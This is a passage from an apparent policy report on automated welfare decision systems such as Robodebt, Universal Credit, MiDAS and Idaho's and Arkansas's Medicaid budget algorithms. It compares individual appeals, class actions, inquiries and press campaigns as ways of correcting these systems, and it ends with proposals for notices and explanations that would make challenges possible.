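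All four agencies were willing to share lessons from the tribunal, but most had no organised way of turning them into better decisions. They often left cases to fairly junior lawyers, sent in the documents and did not attend the hearing. They made particularly little use of cases that settled, although a settlement can suggest that the agency expected to lose. Only Comcare and the disability agency could show an agency-wide approach. Services Australia could not, even though the Robodebt royal commission had criticised this gap in 2023.

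The study describes procedures but does not measure whether any agency's decisions improved. It also predates the new tribunal's first months of work. The Ombudsman recommended that agencies regularly report reversals, settlements and withdrawals to senior managers, and train staff in the tribunal's new powers.

### A harmful scheme that is lawful

Robodebt ended because it was illegal. Carney asks what would happen to a lawful scheme with all of Robodebt's other features. He also imagines one that used machine learning or a large language model and promised politically attractive savings. He doubts that either would have ended under the old rules without a change of government.

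Suppose a new law let the department estimate income by any reasonable method, and its software made poor estimates for casual workers. A woman who appealed with her payslips could persuade the tribunal to use her real earnings. But a court could not declare the method unlawful, whereas the Federal Court did declare averaging unlawful in Amato's case. The department could correct her debt without changing the software.

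Kyrou's definition of a systemic issue would cover such a scheme because it includes harmful practices as well as legal errors. The tribunal could publish its rulings, and the president could issue a notice that the department would have to answer within three months. Neither step would force the department to give up the savings. Carney concludes that the reforms have restored adequate ways to correct individual errors and show some promise, still untested, for addressing wider harms, but do little about the pressures within government that produce such schemes.

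He also doubts that people would find out enough to appeal effectively. Australia's transparency rules would still let the department keep the workings of such a system secret. A casual worker might know that software had estimated her income but not that it regularly made the same mistake about people like her.

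## Whether automation or policy weakened appeals

Officials could have caused much of the harm described so far without computers. The claim that automation weakened appeals is therefore a comparison. It means that appeals corrected fewer wrong decisions, and changed fewer later ones, than they would have if staff had carried out the same policy by hand. The argument for it has five premises:

1. Software makes decisions on a scale that staff could not match, and so makes more errors than an appeal system can handle.
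2. It repeats the same error in every similar case.
3. It leaves recipients to disprove a debt that an official would have had to establish.
4. It removes the official who could have explained the decision or fixed it.
5. It divides a decision among several computer systems, so that nobody can see or correct the whole.

All five could describe automated systems accurately without supporting the claim that automation weakened appeals. If a government would have made people disprove their debts anyway, automation did not cause that burden.

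### Human officials did similar things

Scholars broadly agree about the harm Robodebt did but, according to Carney, disagree about how much law, bureaucracy or technology was to blame. The Australian sociologist Paul Henman denies that the scheme was a "techno-failure" in the subtitle of *Robodebt Cultures and Useful Idiots* (2025), which Carney places among the works that blame an "overly responsive" public service culture. In *A failure of artificial intelligence*, Graycar and Masters (2021) blame a malign bureaucratic process meant, directly or indirectly, to harm and stigmatise people on benefits. They regard automation in government as inevitable and often useful.

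Good historical evidence supports the view that policy, rather than automation, weakened appeals. Centrelink staff sometimes averaged income before Robodebt. Dutch officials and judges applied the all-or-nothing rule themselves. In the 1980s, when people made the decisions, the US Social Security Administration defied court rulings on disability benefits.

The American dispute grew out of a 1980 law that required the agency to review disability benefits regularly. The agency sped up these reviews in March 1981, and over about three years state examiners ended the benefits of nearly half a million people, many of whom were as ill as when they first qualified. In 1981 and 1982 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the agency needed evidence of medical improvement before it could stop a benefit. The agency published notices rejecting these rulings for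 everyone except the people who had won them, and told its examiners and administrative law judges to keep using its own test.

A woman in California whose arthritis had not improved could therefore lose her benefit under a test that the court for her region had rejected. To benefit from that court's ruling, she might have to take her own case to federal court. In 1983 Judge William Gray pointed out in a class action, *Lopez v. Heckler*, that this favoured people with the money and strength to keep appealing. He ordered the agency to follow the rulings, although the Supreme Court left part of his order suspended during the government's appeal.

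About 200,000 people won their benefits back through appeals. Several state governments, whose employees made the first decisions, refused to keep ending benefits under the agency's rules. The agency suspended the reviews in April 1984. Later that year, Congress required evidence of medical improvement before benefits could be ended, but it did not ban non-acquiescence.

Like the American agency, the Australian department followed rulings against it only in the cases they decided, so non-acquiescence doesn't depend on automation. The American agency was more open about it and defied appeals courts rather than a tribunal. But it needed thousands of people to carry out its policy, and some of their employers refused, whereas Robodebt's software kept producing debts without anyone having to agree to each one.

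### Scale, repetition and the burden of proof

American examiners ended benefits for about 160,000 people a year, not far below Robodebt's average of 183,000 debts a year. Human staff can therefore make harmful decisions on this scale if a government employs enough of them. At one stage the Australian department was sending up to 20,000 notices a week, about as many as the debts its staff had previously calculated by hand in a year. Spending one hour on each notice would have required more than 500 full-time officials.

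Automation made it cheap to raise huge numbers of debts, but the reason for raising them came from policy. Moynihan's *Robodebt* reports that the scheme aimed to save $4.77 billion through debt recovery and lower public service costs. Checking each file properly would have reduced both savings.

Staff who follow a bad rule can repeat an error as consistently as software. Australian officials apportioned wages for years, and the Dutch rule repeatedly produced the same unfair result. Software differs mainly in leaving no room for exceptions. Dedyaev (2026), in *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration*, notes that an official can soften a rule for one person, but if the rule is written into code, the system has to be redesigned.

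Identical errors can also make appeals more useful. Hall (2022), in *A Judge Over Your Mechanical Shoulder*, a thesis on judicial review of automated systems, suggests that a challenge to one automated decision is more likely to reveal a fault that affects many people. If software misreads every payslip of a certain kind, one appeal can lead the agency to correct all those errors, whereas correcting an official's misreading of a single payslip helps only one claimant. Repeated errors therefore weaken appeals only if the agency ignores what it learns from each appeal.

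Who bears the burden of proof is largely a matter of policy. Software can hold a discrepancy until an official obtains evidence from the employer. Staff can also demand that claimants prove their innocence, as they did when Britain's tax office hired a contractor, Concentrix, to check tax credits.

Software selected suspicious claims, partly using credit reference data, and Concentrix staff then made the decisions. Hall describes a 19-year-old single mother who lost her payments because the data linked her to a former tenant of her home, a 74-year-old man who had died. Concentrix suspected that they were a couple. Claimants did not learn that predictive software had helped to select them, so they could not correct the data behind the suspicion. The contract gave Concentrix a financial incentive to stop payments.

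Claimants asked for an internal review in 39 per cent of the cases in which Concentrix reduced or stopped an award, and 85 per cent of those reviews went in their favour. Internal review therefore reversed about a third of the adverse decisions. Staff made these decisions and still made a great many errors. Although many claimants sought review, the results do not show how many errors remained in the 61 per cent of cases that were not reviewed.

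Automation and the reversed burden of proof reinforced each other in Robodebt. An official who investigates a discrepancy can continue when the recipient doesn't reply. Software working without an investigator needs a rule for that situation, and the department chose to treat silence as grounds for a debt. This let it raise debts without paying for investigations.

### Staff who cannot explain the payment

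Universal Credit goes to about 8 million British households, according to the Institute for Government (2026). Software recalculates the payment every month from the earnings employers report to the tax office. If only a claimant's earnings change, no official takes part.

*Universal Credit and Automated Decision Making* (Griffiths, 2021) draws on interviews with 90 claimants in 53 households and repeat interviews with 63 of them in 2020. Staff often could not explain why someone's payment had fallen or stopped. Claimants who disputed a payment could spend months going back and forth between work coaches, case managers and debt staff. The same problem could then return, because the software made a new calculation the next month.

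Many participants who had received tax credits found them easier to understand than Universal Credit, since tax credit payments were usually fixed for a year. This is useful evidence about Universal Credit, but it doesn't isolate the effect of automation, because the new benefit also combined six older ones and changed payments monthly. The researchers set out to study couples' work and finances, not software, and their sample cannot show how common these difficulties were nationally.

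The Child Poverty Action Group's *You reap what you code* (2024) reports that payment statements leave out parts of the benefit if the system does not recognise that a claimant might qualify for them. An adviser described a woman who was responsible for her nephew and received child benefit for him, but did not know that Universal Credit should also include an amount for him. If her statement had listed that amount as zero, she would have had something to question. Its designers could have included that line and still automated the calculation.

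The government also chose to close offices. Griffiths reports that about 100 jobcentres, or 15 per cent of the department's estate, closed to the public between 2016 and 2018. Automation made the closures more practical, but the department could instead have used the time saved to help people with disputes.

Sometimes the software removed a way to communicate just when people needed it. During a later re-check of Universal Credit claims, the department froze claimants' online journals when it ended their awards, so they could no longer use them to request an internal review. The letters demanding repayment did not give the postal address for requesting one. Hall reports that the department found something incorrect in 125,000 cases and that just over 14,500 people, or about 12 per cent, had requested a review by July 2022. That is much lower than the 39 per cent in the Concentrix cases, but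 the two groups faced different accusations and losses, so the frozen journals may explain only part of the gap.

Even an official who wants to correct an error may not control the information that caused it. Adelmant and Raso (2025), in *Data Entry and Decision Chains*, argue that Universal Credit spreads responsibility along a chain that includes private companies and landlords. A payroll clerk who enters a payment date may affect an employee's benefit without knowing it. Adelmant and Raso conclude that the chain makes errors hard for everyone in it to recognise and correct.

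Older benefits also relied on employers' records, but a claimant who handed in her own payslip knew what information the official had and could point to the relevant line. When the data arrives automatically, she may be unable to do either. Of the five premises, this one depends most directly on automation, although a government could still make one office responsible for resolving errors anywhere in the chain.

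### Two wages in one month

A dispute about payment dates tested whether a government could refuse to correct an unfair result because of how its software was designed. Universal Credit counts the wages a person receives in each fixed monthly assessment period. If an employer pays early because payday falls on a weekend, the person can receive two wage payments in one period and none in another.

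This can cost her money even though her annual salary is unchanged. Parents can earn a certain amount each month, called the work allowance, before their benefit falls. In 2018 the allowance was £192 for a parent who also received help with housing costs, and every further pound of earnings reduced the benefit by 63p. Suppose a mother takes home £800 a month and would receive £1,000 in benefit if she had no earnings.

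| Wages counted | First month | Second month | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in each month | £617 | £617 | £1,234 |
| Both in the first month | £113 | £1,000 | £1,113 |

She loses £121 because she cannot use her work allowance in the month when the software counts no wages. She also has to get through a month on £504 less benefit than usual.

Four single mothers challenged this result in *Johnson*. The department told the court that an automated fix would require rebuilding the benefit calculator and would cost at least £7.35 million. Correcting one payment by hand would take about an hour and a half. In 2019 the High Court read the regulations as allowing officials to adjust the figures, but the department appealed.

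In June 2020, the Court of Appeal accepted that the government had written the regulations so that a computer could do the calculation, and it declined to read a general power of adjustment into them. Automation had therefore influenced what the law allowed an official to do. But the court also held that it was irrational to leave this particular problem unsolved, and it did not believe that a programming solution was impossible.

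The department accepted the ruling and, in November 2020, changed the regulations so that staff could move a wage to another month, at first only if the claimant noticed the problem. Staff did this 8,300 times between late March and the end of August 2021. At an hour and a half each, those corrections would have taken about 15 full-time staff, a small number for a benefit with millions of claimants. Around July 2021 the department added software that detected many of the affected payments, which staff then corrected by hand.

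Griffiths presents the case as evidence that Universal Credit's design restricts reform. The department's claims about cost delayed a fix, but the court rejected them, and the department then found a cheaper fix than rebuilding the calculator. The senior official responsible for Universal Credit later said the problem could be solved without breaking the system's "core concepts".

However, the solution left out people paid weekly or every four weeks, and Hall found that the detection software missed cases in which a wage belonged in the previous month. (Hall thanks a solicitor at the Child Poverty Action Group, which represented three of the four women, but the details come largely from ministers' answers to parliament.) Similar legal challenges later failed, according to Griffiths, because the courts did not consider the results unfair enough to be irrational. Those claimants lost because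 the legal test was demanding, not because anyone had proved that the software could not be changed.

The department also tried to limit the ruling's effect on past payments. A hospital records assistant received no Universal Credit for four separate months in 2020 because the software had counted two wages in each. Two of the four decisions came after the Court of Appeal's judgment. The department accepted that her circumstances matched those in *Johnson* but argued that no claimant could rely on the judgment for months that began before the new regulations, and a tribunal agreed.

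In the Upper Tribunal case *JN v SSWP (UC)* (2023), the department accepted that its old calculation method was unlawful but still defended decisions that had used it. Judge Wright rejected that argument and told the department to decide the claimant's entitlement again. The department's position resembled American non-acquiescence. Lawyers and officials chose that position, and they could have taken it even if staff had done every calculation on paper.

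### Comparing software with investigators in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency provides the closest thing to a controlled comparison. It re-examined fraud findings that nobody had appealed, and reversed 85 per cent of those the computer had made alone and 44 per cent of those an investigator had handled. There are several reasons to doubt that the investigators' involvement explains the difference.

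The agency did not assign cases at random. MiDAS automatically found fraud when people failed to answer its questionnaire, so the investigators may have received more cases in which the claimant had replied. Suppose reviewers reverse 20 per cent of findings based on good evidence and 90 per cent of findings based on poor evidence. If poor evidence accounted for 93 per cent of the computer's cases and 34 per cent of the investigators' cases, the reversal rates would be 85 and 44 per cent even if the investigators' involvement had made no difference.

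Both groups also began with a computer flag, so the comparison is between software acting alone and staff following up its flags. It cannot show what investigators would have found if they had chosen their own cases. Investigators, like the software, had also accepted averaged wages as evidence. If averaging accounted for 72 per cent of all reversals in staff-handled cases, as it did halfway through the re-review, it explained about 32 of the 44 percentage points.

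Dedyaev cites a survey of 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms, which found that the oversight often did not provide meaningful control. A reviewer can lend authority to a result without correcting it. Michigan's staff-handled cases fit that pattern.

The re-review required weekly wage records, which further complicates the comparison. If investigators had already collected more records, their findings would have been easier to uphold, whether or not their original judgment was better. The agency also re-examined only findings that nobody had appealed. If people wrongly accused by an investigator were more likely to appeal, their cases would be missing from the re-review, and the reversal rate for investigators' findings would look too low.

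Investigators still probably prevented some errors, because they could obtain information that MiDAS did not use, but how many is unknown. The figures also concern the quality of first decisions. To test whether automation weakened appeals, researchers would need to know what share of the wrongly accused people in each group appealed and won. The total of 4,955 fraud cases settled on appeal does not separate the two groups.

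### Separate and combined effects

People disagree about causes partly because they define technology differently. In *Robodebt*, Clarke, Michael and Abbas study the scheme as the failure of an information system, but they count its political sponsors, its users and the people it affected as part of that system. On that definition, blaming the system includes blaming the policy. It is more informative to ask whether a particular harm would have remained if staff had carried out the same policy, and whether it would have remained if software had carried out a better one.

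The reversed burden of proof, the use of averages as evidence and the refusal to follow rulings were matters of policy, because they would all have remained if staff had done the work. Automation made each additional decision cost almost nothing, removed the people who might have made an exception or refused to take part, and caused some of the confusion when data passed between organisations. The loss of knowledgeable officials required both automation and policy, since software made it possible to manage with fewer of them and the government decided to do so.

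Dedyaev compares six American welfare systems and gives institutions most of the responsibility, concluding that the most important factor is whether the state or the recipient bears the consequences of an error. A Los Angeles programme, for example, uses predictions to offer people help before they become homeless, so a mistaken prediction mainly costs the county money. This is a reasonable explanation of why an error in MiDAS did so much more harm, but the two systems also used different technology, since MiDAS applied fixed rules instead of making predictions.

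Dedyaev also argues that a harmful system is much easier to start than to reverse, and says that reversing MiDAS took nine years. That period ends with the compensation settlement, but the agency stopped automatic fraud findings after 22 months. Changing the software was therefore much quicker than compensating the people it had harmed.

Combining automation with bad policy had its largest effect on the number of wrong decisions left for appeals to correct. The table uses Robodebt's volumes and the error rate of about 95 per cent that the department's 2014 analysis implied for averaging. The 5 per cent error rate for a sound method is hypothetical.

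| | Wrong debts a year with a sound method | Wrong debts a year with averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Staff, 20,000 debts a year | 1,000 | 19,000 |
| Software, 183,000 debts a year | 9,150 | 173,850 |

Averaging by hand adds 18,000 wrong debts a year, and automating the sound method adds 8,150. Automating averaging adds 172,850, which is 146,700 more than the sum of the two separate increases. About 85 per cent of the 172,850 therefore arises only because the government automated an unsound method.

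In practice, the software could not have raised 183,000 sound debts a year at the same cost, because someone would have had to obtain people's fortnightly earnings records. Robodebt raised so many debts partly because the department had stopped doing that work.

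## Which challenges have stopped or changed automated systems

When one rule produces thousands of wrong decisions, individual appeals correct them one at a time. Stopping the rule usually takes a different kind of challenge. Lawyers can bring a class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position, or a test case, in which one person's dispute settles a question that affects many others. Politicians can set up a public inquiry, and campaigners and journalists can embarrass a government into dropping the system.

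| Route | What is in dispute | Who benefits from a win | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual appeal | One person's result | That person | Tribunal rulings on Robodebt |
| Test case | A point of law | Everyone to whom the agency applies the ruling | Amato's case against Robodebt |
| Class action | The rule and how the agency uses it | Every member of the class | Idaho's care budgets |
| Public inquiry | How the scheme came about and who was responsible | Whoever the government then decides to help | The Robodebt royal commission |
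| Press campaign | Whether the government can defend the system in public | Whoever the government then decides to help | British exam grades in 2020 |

A tribunal can often settle one appeal without deciding whether the rule behind the decision is sound. A class action challenges the rule itself, so the agency gains less by quietly correcting one person's payment. The people suing share the cost and can use discovery, which requires each side to hand over documents and answer questions under oath. If they win, the judge can order the agency to change how it treats everyone.

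### Idaho's secret budget formula

Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes, pays for care that lets about 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities in Idaho live in the community instead of in an institution. To set each person's yearly budget, an assessor visits, records the person's needs on a six-page form and enters the answers into the state's software, which starts with a fixed sum and adds or subtracts an amount for each answer. The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) gives the example of a woman whose budget for 2011–12 started at $24,476.75. The software subtracted $3,190.68 for her age, added $8,881.87 for her living situation and made further adjustments. Her care plan then had to fit within the total.

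People could once ask a member of staff to reconsider the figure, and 62 per cent of budgets went up after reconsideration. The state abolished that step, leaving an informal review by one of two managers, who could raise a budget only if the person's "health and safety" required it. Nobody had defined the phrase, and the managers gave no reasons when they refused. The next stage was a hearing, but the hearing officer could not change a budget and could only uphold the decision on the care plan or send it back.

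People also could not use the assessor's scoring booklet as evidence at the hearing, because the agency was protecting the publisher's copyright. Without the booklet, they could not prove that the assessor had made a mistake when copying scores from many pages onto worksheets and adding them up. A mistake of a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars.

When the state cut budgets in 2011, it refused to release the formula, calling it a trade secret, according to ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*. The ACLU, a civil liberties organisation, represents the participants, who sued in January 2012. The court stopped the cuts and restored budgets to their pre-July 2011 level, first for the people who had sued and later for everyone in the programme. In 2015 a federal appeals court agreed that the state's letters had to give reasons for a reduction (Willamette Law Online's *K.W. v.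 Armstrong* (2015)).

Discovery showed how poor the formula was, which a participant could not have learned from her own budget alone. The state started with 3,512 participants' records from 2009 and 2010 and threw out about 1,300 because they were plainly wrong. Many others had missing or unbelievable entries, including a budget of $24 million for one person. The software ended up using 733 records, about a fifth of the original number. State officials estimated that the formula gave 10 to 15 per cent of people too little, or 360 to 540 people, but they had never checked how many it actually affected.

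In March 2016 Judge Lynn Winmill ruled that the formula was so unreliable that it deprived people of benefits arbitrarily and violated due process. He gave the state 90 days to produce four plans. One was to improve the formula and test it regularly. The other three concerned individual appeals. The state had to define "health and safety", let people use the scoring booklet, and make sure each person had someone competent to help before it confirmed a cut. The two sides also agreed that participants and the public could inspect and copy the formula and its data.

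Few participants could have paid for such a case alone. The judge ordered the state to pay their lawyers $400,234 for four years' work, not counting their work on the motions he was then deciding. That is about $111 for each of the 3,600 participants.

Replacing the formula has been much harder than exposing it. In a settlement that the court approved in January 2017, Idaho agreed to build a new system, aiming to finish in 2019. It missed that date and then a court deadline of June 2022. The state had chosen an assessment whose publisher would not let participants see the manual. In August 2023 a judge ruled that keeping the manual secret would be unconstitutional. The publisher then refused to work with Idaho, so the state had to start again.

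In March 2025 the US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2025) held the state in contempt for breaking its obligations. Winmill thought it was a close call because the state had made serious efforts, but he found that it had not taken every reasonable step. By then a special master, an expert appointed by the court to supervise the work, was helping the two sides choose a new tool. They had not finished by September 2025, more than 13 years after the lawsuit began, according to ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool* (2025).

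The participants were better off than these delays suggest, because the settlement lets them return to a budget calculated under the system that preceded the disputed formula, if that budget is higher, until the new system is ready. But the lawsuit also hindered repairs. A programme manager testified that the state had always meant to test the formula regularly but had stopped on legal advice during the case.

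### Arkansas's home-care hours

Arkansas used software to decide how many hours of home care to give elderly and disabled people on Medicaid. Until 2016, a nurse assessed each person and set the hours. According to *ARChoices*, Legal Aid of Arkansas' guide for people whose hours had been cut, the nurse still asked more than 280 questions after the change, but an algorithm then sorted the person into one of 23 groups, and the group determined the hours.

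The people who sued said the change had cut their hours by an average of 43 per cent, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017). A cut of that size would reduce 56 hours a week, the maximum under one of the earlier programmes, to about 32.

The state argued that the algorithm was more objective than nurses, who could show favouritism. That is a reasonable concern, since two nurses might give different hours of care to people with the same needs. But consistency doesn't help if everyone in a group gets too few hours.

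An individual appeal could do little about that. A woman who showed that the nurse had recorded an answer wrongly might move to a different group, but her appeal would not change the hours assigned to each group. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agency made exceptions for individuals who sued but resisted a wider audit or a change to the algorithm. The Australian government responded to Robodebt rulings in much the same way.

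Seven people brought the main state lawsuit in January 2017. The agency argued that they should have finished their individual appeals first. In November 2017, the Arkansas Supreme Court rejected that argument and upheld a temporary order that stopped the agency from reducing their hours. If the agency had won, each plaintiff might have spent months in hearings that could not change the rule.

On 14 May 2018 Judge Wendell Griffen barred the agency from using the algorithm because it had not given the public proper notice before adopting the rule. The ruling left the agency free to adopt the same method again by the correct procedure. The agency proposed an emergency rule, and legislators approved it the same week, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018).

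The dispute then turned to whether the agency had disobeyed the judge. In April 2019 the state Supreme Court overturned a contempt order against the agency. Chief Justice Dan Kemp dissented, writing that the agency appeared to have "circumvented" the May ruling by "running to the legislature", the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported.

The Arkansas plaintiffs got rid of the original algorithm about two years after suing, when the state replaced it with another assessment tool, ARIA, in 2019. Pi and colleagues report that litigation continued until 2023, about six years after it began, when the state settled and agreed to pay damages and explain future reductions in detail. Idaho's participants won a much stronger ruling, because the judge found fault with the formula itself, but they are still waiting for its replacement.

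### Inquiries and press campaigns

Public inquiries can obtain documents and question officials without anyone having to sue. They are good at establishing what happened, but they often start late and can usually only recommend changes. Australia's royal commission reported in 2023, more than three years after Amato's lawsuit helped end averaging. The Dutch parliamentary inquiry led to the cabinet's resignation in January 2021, but the country's highest administrative court had already abandoned the all-or-nothing rule in October 2019.

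Public pressure can work much faster. In August 2020 an algorithm lowered nearly 40 per cent of A-level grades, which British universities use to select students. After protests and legal threats, the government went back to teachers' assessments within days. The harm reached all the affected students at once, the cause was obvious, and the government had another set of grades ready. Pi and colleagues found the same conditions in three other disputes that ended within a year.

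Benefit recipients seldom have these advantages. They get their letters at different times, may not know that software was involved, and may be ashamed to talk about a debt. Between 2021 and 2023 the campaign group Human Rights Watch documented errors in Jordan's Takaful programme, which ranks households for cash assistance using indicators such as their utility use. Poor families were losing out, but the government was still ranking households this way in 2024.

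In 2021, public outcry and pressure from legislators reversed mass lockouts caused by the fraud controls of California's unemployment agency (Stewart 2026, *Beyond Explanation*). The people affected never obtained evidence about how the system worked.

The best time to object may be before anyone loses a benefit. Missouri published a new algorithm for deciding who qualified for certain Medicaid services and invited comments before using it. Legal aid groups and an audit found errors, and the state delayed the launch. It switched to the new algorithm by October 2024, and fewer people have lost their services than first projected. This result depended on the state publishing its method and on groups having the skill to test it.

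### How often challenges succeed

Two studies from 2026 classify the outcomes of many disputes over algorithms. Pi and colleagues searched a public database of AI incidents, two earlier academic collections and the news. They found 87 candidate cases and kept 43 in which identifiable people had made specific demands of those responsible for a system. They stopped adding cases when further ones revealed no new patterns. This is a sensible way to find out what kinds of things happen, but not how often.

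The table counts the outcomes they recorded. A dispute can appear in more than one row.

| Outcome | Disputes out of 43 |
|---|---|
| The organisation abandoned the system | 16 |
| Wider change in policy or practice | 15 |
| Payment or restoration of what people had lost | 7 |
| The organisation repaired the system | 5 |
| Little or no change | 6 |
| Still unresolved, with no other result | 7 |

Only about one in six disputes in the collection led to payment or restoration, while more than a third ended with the organisation abandoning the system. Some disputes that led to neither payment nor restoration may not have involved individual losses that anyone could repay. Most of the disputes were unrelated to public benefits. Some concerned chatbots or facial recognition, and others were protests by Google employees.

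Stewart's study is larger, with 168 cases from 2012 to 2025. It counts a challenge as successful if it led to a settlement of at least $50,000, a judgment for the person suing, a court order or a formal finding by a regulator. By that standard, 102 of the 120 resolved cases (85 per cent) succeeded. Of the 30 cases listed under government benefits, 21 succeeded, two failed and seven were still pending.

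These rates are much too high to indicate an ordinary claimant's chances. Stewart drew cases from court databases, journalism and campaigners' lists, which tend to leave out people who gave up or never found a lawyer. The study also took settlements above $50,000, consent decrees and formal findings from regulators' published actions, and nearly all of these count as successes by definition. Stewart acknowledges substantial selection effects and lists administrative appeals among the cases that may be missing.

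Suppose 100 of 1,000 challenges succeed, and a researcher finds 60 of the successes but only 18 of the 900 failures. The researcher would report a success rate of 77 per cent, when the true rate is 10 per cent.

A challenge can also meet the definition of success even if each person receives little money. In a class the size of Idaho's, a settlement of $50,000 would come to about $14 per person. Even Bauserman's $20 million settlement in Michigan would average only about $500 per person if the state divided it among all roughly 40,000 people in its fraud cases.

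Checking the benefit cases against court records and other accounts reveals further problems:

- Stewart codes Idaho as a success in 2016, and the ACLU lists the case as "Won". Both descriptions are fair for the ruling and the release of the formula. Pi and colleagues code the formula as abandoned, but the state had still not put a new one in place when the judge found it in contempt in 2025.
- Stewart codes Arkansas as a success in 2019, the year the state changed tools. The settlement that included damages came four years later.
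- Indiana appears twice. The list records a failed challenge to the state's automated welfare system in 2012, and then a $78 million success in *Indiana v. IBM*. In the second case the state was suing its own contractor, so the money was not compensation for people who had lost benefits.
- At least six of the 21 successes did not concern benefits. They include the exam grades, British visa applications, an audit of New York's hiring-algorithm law and two entries for litigation over the UK Post Office's accounting software.

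A victory may also have no immediate effect if the government seeks to appeal, as it did after the South African relief grant ruling.

Stewart's most striking result concerns evidence. People who obtained at least some information about how a system treated them or others succeeded in 101 of 109 resolved cases, compared with one of 11 who obtained none. (The text describes three of the defeats as cases with access, while the case list records them as having none. Moving them would make it one in 14, which hardly alters the contrast.)

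Stewart warns that this doesn't prove access caused the wins, because judges may grant discovery more readily in strong cases and lawyers may turn down cases they can't prove. The Idaho case is better evidence that access matters, since the judge relied directly on faults that discovery had exposed.

### What individual appeals still contribute

Group challenges are too slow for a person who cannot pay the rent. In Australia, an internal review and a tribunal case can together take about five months. Idaho's participants waited more than four years for a ruling on the formula. They could wait because a court order protected their budgets in the meantime, but many people in class actions have no such protection.

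Individual appeals also produce much of the evidence for larger cases. Winmill found Idaho's formula unreliable partly because 62 per cent of budgets rose after reconsideration. He also relied on Penny Klossner, a service coordinator who had helped people appeal. She described hours of gathering documents, hearings of two to four hours, and clients who mostly could not read the notice. Dedyaev calls an effective appeal procedure the only means of reversal built into a benefits system, since lawsuits, legislation and scandals come from outside it.

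Lawyers often find their test cases through individual appeals. An adviser who sees one client with an inexplicable benefit cut may blame a careless assessor, but after twenty similar clients she has reason to suspect the software. Chaplin's dispute over a debt of about $800 began as an ordinary appeal and went through the Full Federal Court to Australia's High Court. If claimants had no one to help them appeal, lawyers would have fewer such cases to choose from.

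A class action also cannot decide what each person needs. The 16 people who represented the class in Idaho also argued that budget cuts put them at risk of having to live in an institution. Winmill refused to decide this for all of them together because their disabilities and alternatives differed too much. Even with a sound formula, an assessor can misjudge how much help someone needs with eating, and that person will need a reviewer who can look at the case and change the budget.

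## How to build AI decision systems so that correction works

Agencies could have removed the causes of most of the failures described so far when they designed their systems. People didn't know what to challenge, reviewers couldn't see or reject the mistake, and agencies changed little after losing. No government in these cases built a system that avoided all of these problems, so there is evidence only for separate parts of a better design.

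### Notices, deadlines and debt collection

An agency that sends someone a debt notice should say that software calculated the debt and include the data and rule the software used. For the woman with the averaged debt, one sentence saying that the software had divided her annual income by 26 would be enough to reveal the mistake. If a recipient doesn't reply, the agency should ask the person's employer for pay records rather than treat silence as agreement.

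Such a notice costs little to produce once the software stores its calculations, but there is no good measure of how many more errors it would help correct. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025), a British survey experiment on attitudes, found that people trusted government more when they read about AI making services efficient, but felt less in control. Trust and the sense of control fell sharply when the description stressed problems such as the lack of a way to challenge decisions. Disclosure without a working appeal could therefore alarm people without helping them.

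Notices also have to reach people, and many in Michigan sat unread in online accounts until the deadline had passed. An agency can send important notices by two routes, record which ones people open, and start the appeal period only when the person opens the notice. Daw and colleagues cite a field experiment in Boulder County, Colorado, which compared text messages with letters as reminders of food assistance interviews. People who got texts completed the interview earlier and were 10 per cent more likely to complete it. The trial did not concern appeals, and a text about money owed can look like a scam. Some people may also leave a notice unopened to keep the appeal period from starting, but the agency can still pursue them if it can prove the debt without their help.

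Once someone disputes a debt, the agency should stop collecting it until a reviewer decides. An Australian internal review and tribunal case can take about 21 weeks. If the $2,600 debt were genuine, waiting that long would cost the government $42 at 4 per cent interest. Some people would dispute valid debts to gain time, and a few of those debts would become impossible to collect. That loss is small compared with the harm of taking a tax refund from someone who owes nothing and needs the money for rent.

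Similarly, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) no longer routinely holds up new Universal Credit claims flagged by its fraud model while officials investigate them. It changed this practice after feedback from claimants and elected representatives, according to the 2024 news report *Universal Credit claims no longer paused while AI fraud checks carried out*.

### What an explanation must contain

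Computer scientists often recommend counterfactual explanations, which tell a person what difference in her data would have changed the result, such as "had your income been $200 lower, you would have been paid". These are easy to generate and understand, and the agency doesn't have to reveal how its software works.

Huang and Grote ask whether such an explanation gives someone grounds to demand that the agency revoke the decision. The explanation only has to be good enough to start a review, but many counterfactuals fail even that test. Both of these would be true for the woman with the averaged debt:

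- Had your earnings been $100 a fortnight or less, you would owe nothing.
- Had your earnings been $2,600 a year or less, you would owe nothing.

The first explanation lets the claimant see the mistake, because she knows she earned nothing in the fortnights when she claimed. The second gives her no reason to doubt the decision, because she did earn $13,000 that year. An agency that wanted fewer appeals could send everyone the second kind. Huang and Grote call this kind of selection "explanation hacking."

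Counterfactuals are even less useful when the legal rule is wrong. The Dutch authority could have told the mother with the missing €200 that she would have kept her benefit if she had proved that payment. This would have been accurate, but it would have taken for granted the all-or-nothing rule she needed to challenge.

Huang and Grote recommend catching data errors by showing people their record and asking them to confirm it. Their example is a woman refused a mortgage because the bank has the wrong debt-to-income ratio. A counterfactual reveals the error only if it mentions the ratio, while the record shows it directly. They think this check would catch every input error, which is optimistic because people overlook wrong figures. The check also would not have exposed averaging, because the annual total was correct, so people need to see the calculation as well as the data.

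An explanation that supports a challenge would therefore contain:

- each figure the software used, where it came from and the period it covers;
- the calculation, step by step;
- the law or policy behind each step;
- the evidence that would change the result, and how to send it.

People could also test the software themselves. Stewart proposes a right to change the inputs and see whether the result changes, without having to file a lawsuit first. The woman could enter her real earnings for each fortnight, see the debt fall to zero and send the result to a reviewer. Stewart contrasts this with telling someone that her risk score is 0.73, which she may understand but cannot check.

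An agency has little reason to restrict such tests when the system applies a fixed rule from public law. With a fraud model, the agency would have to limit the number of tests, because people could use repeated tests to reconstruct the model or learn how to avoid detection. Huang and Grote suggest that a case worker help people choose which questions to ask. This would be expensive, but without help, the people who understand the system best would gain the most.

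### Reviewers who can disagree with the software

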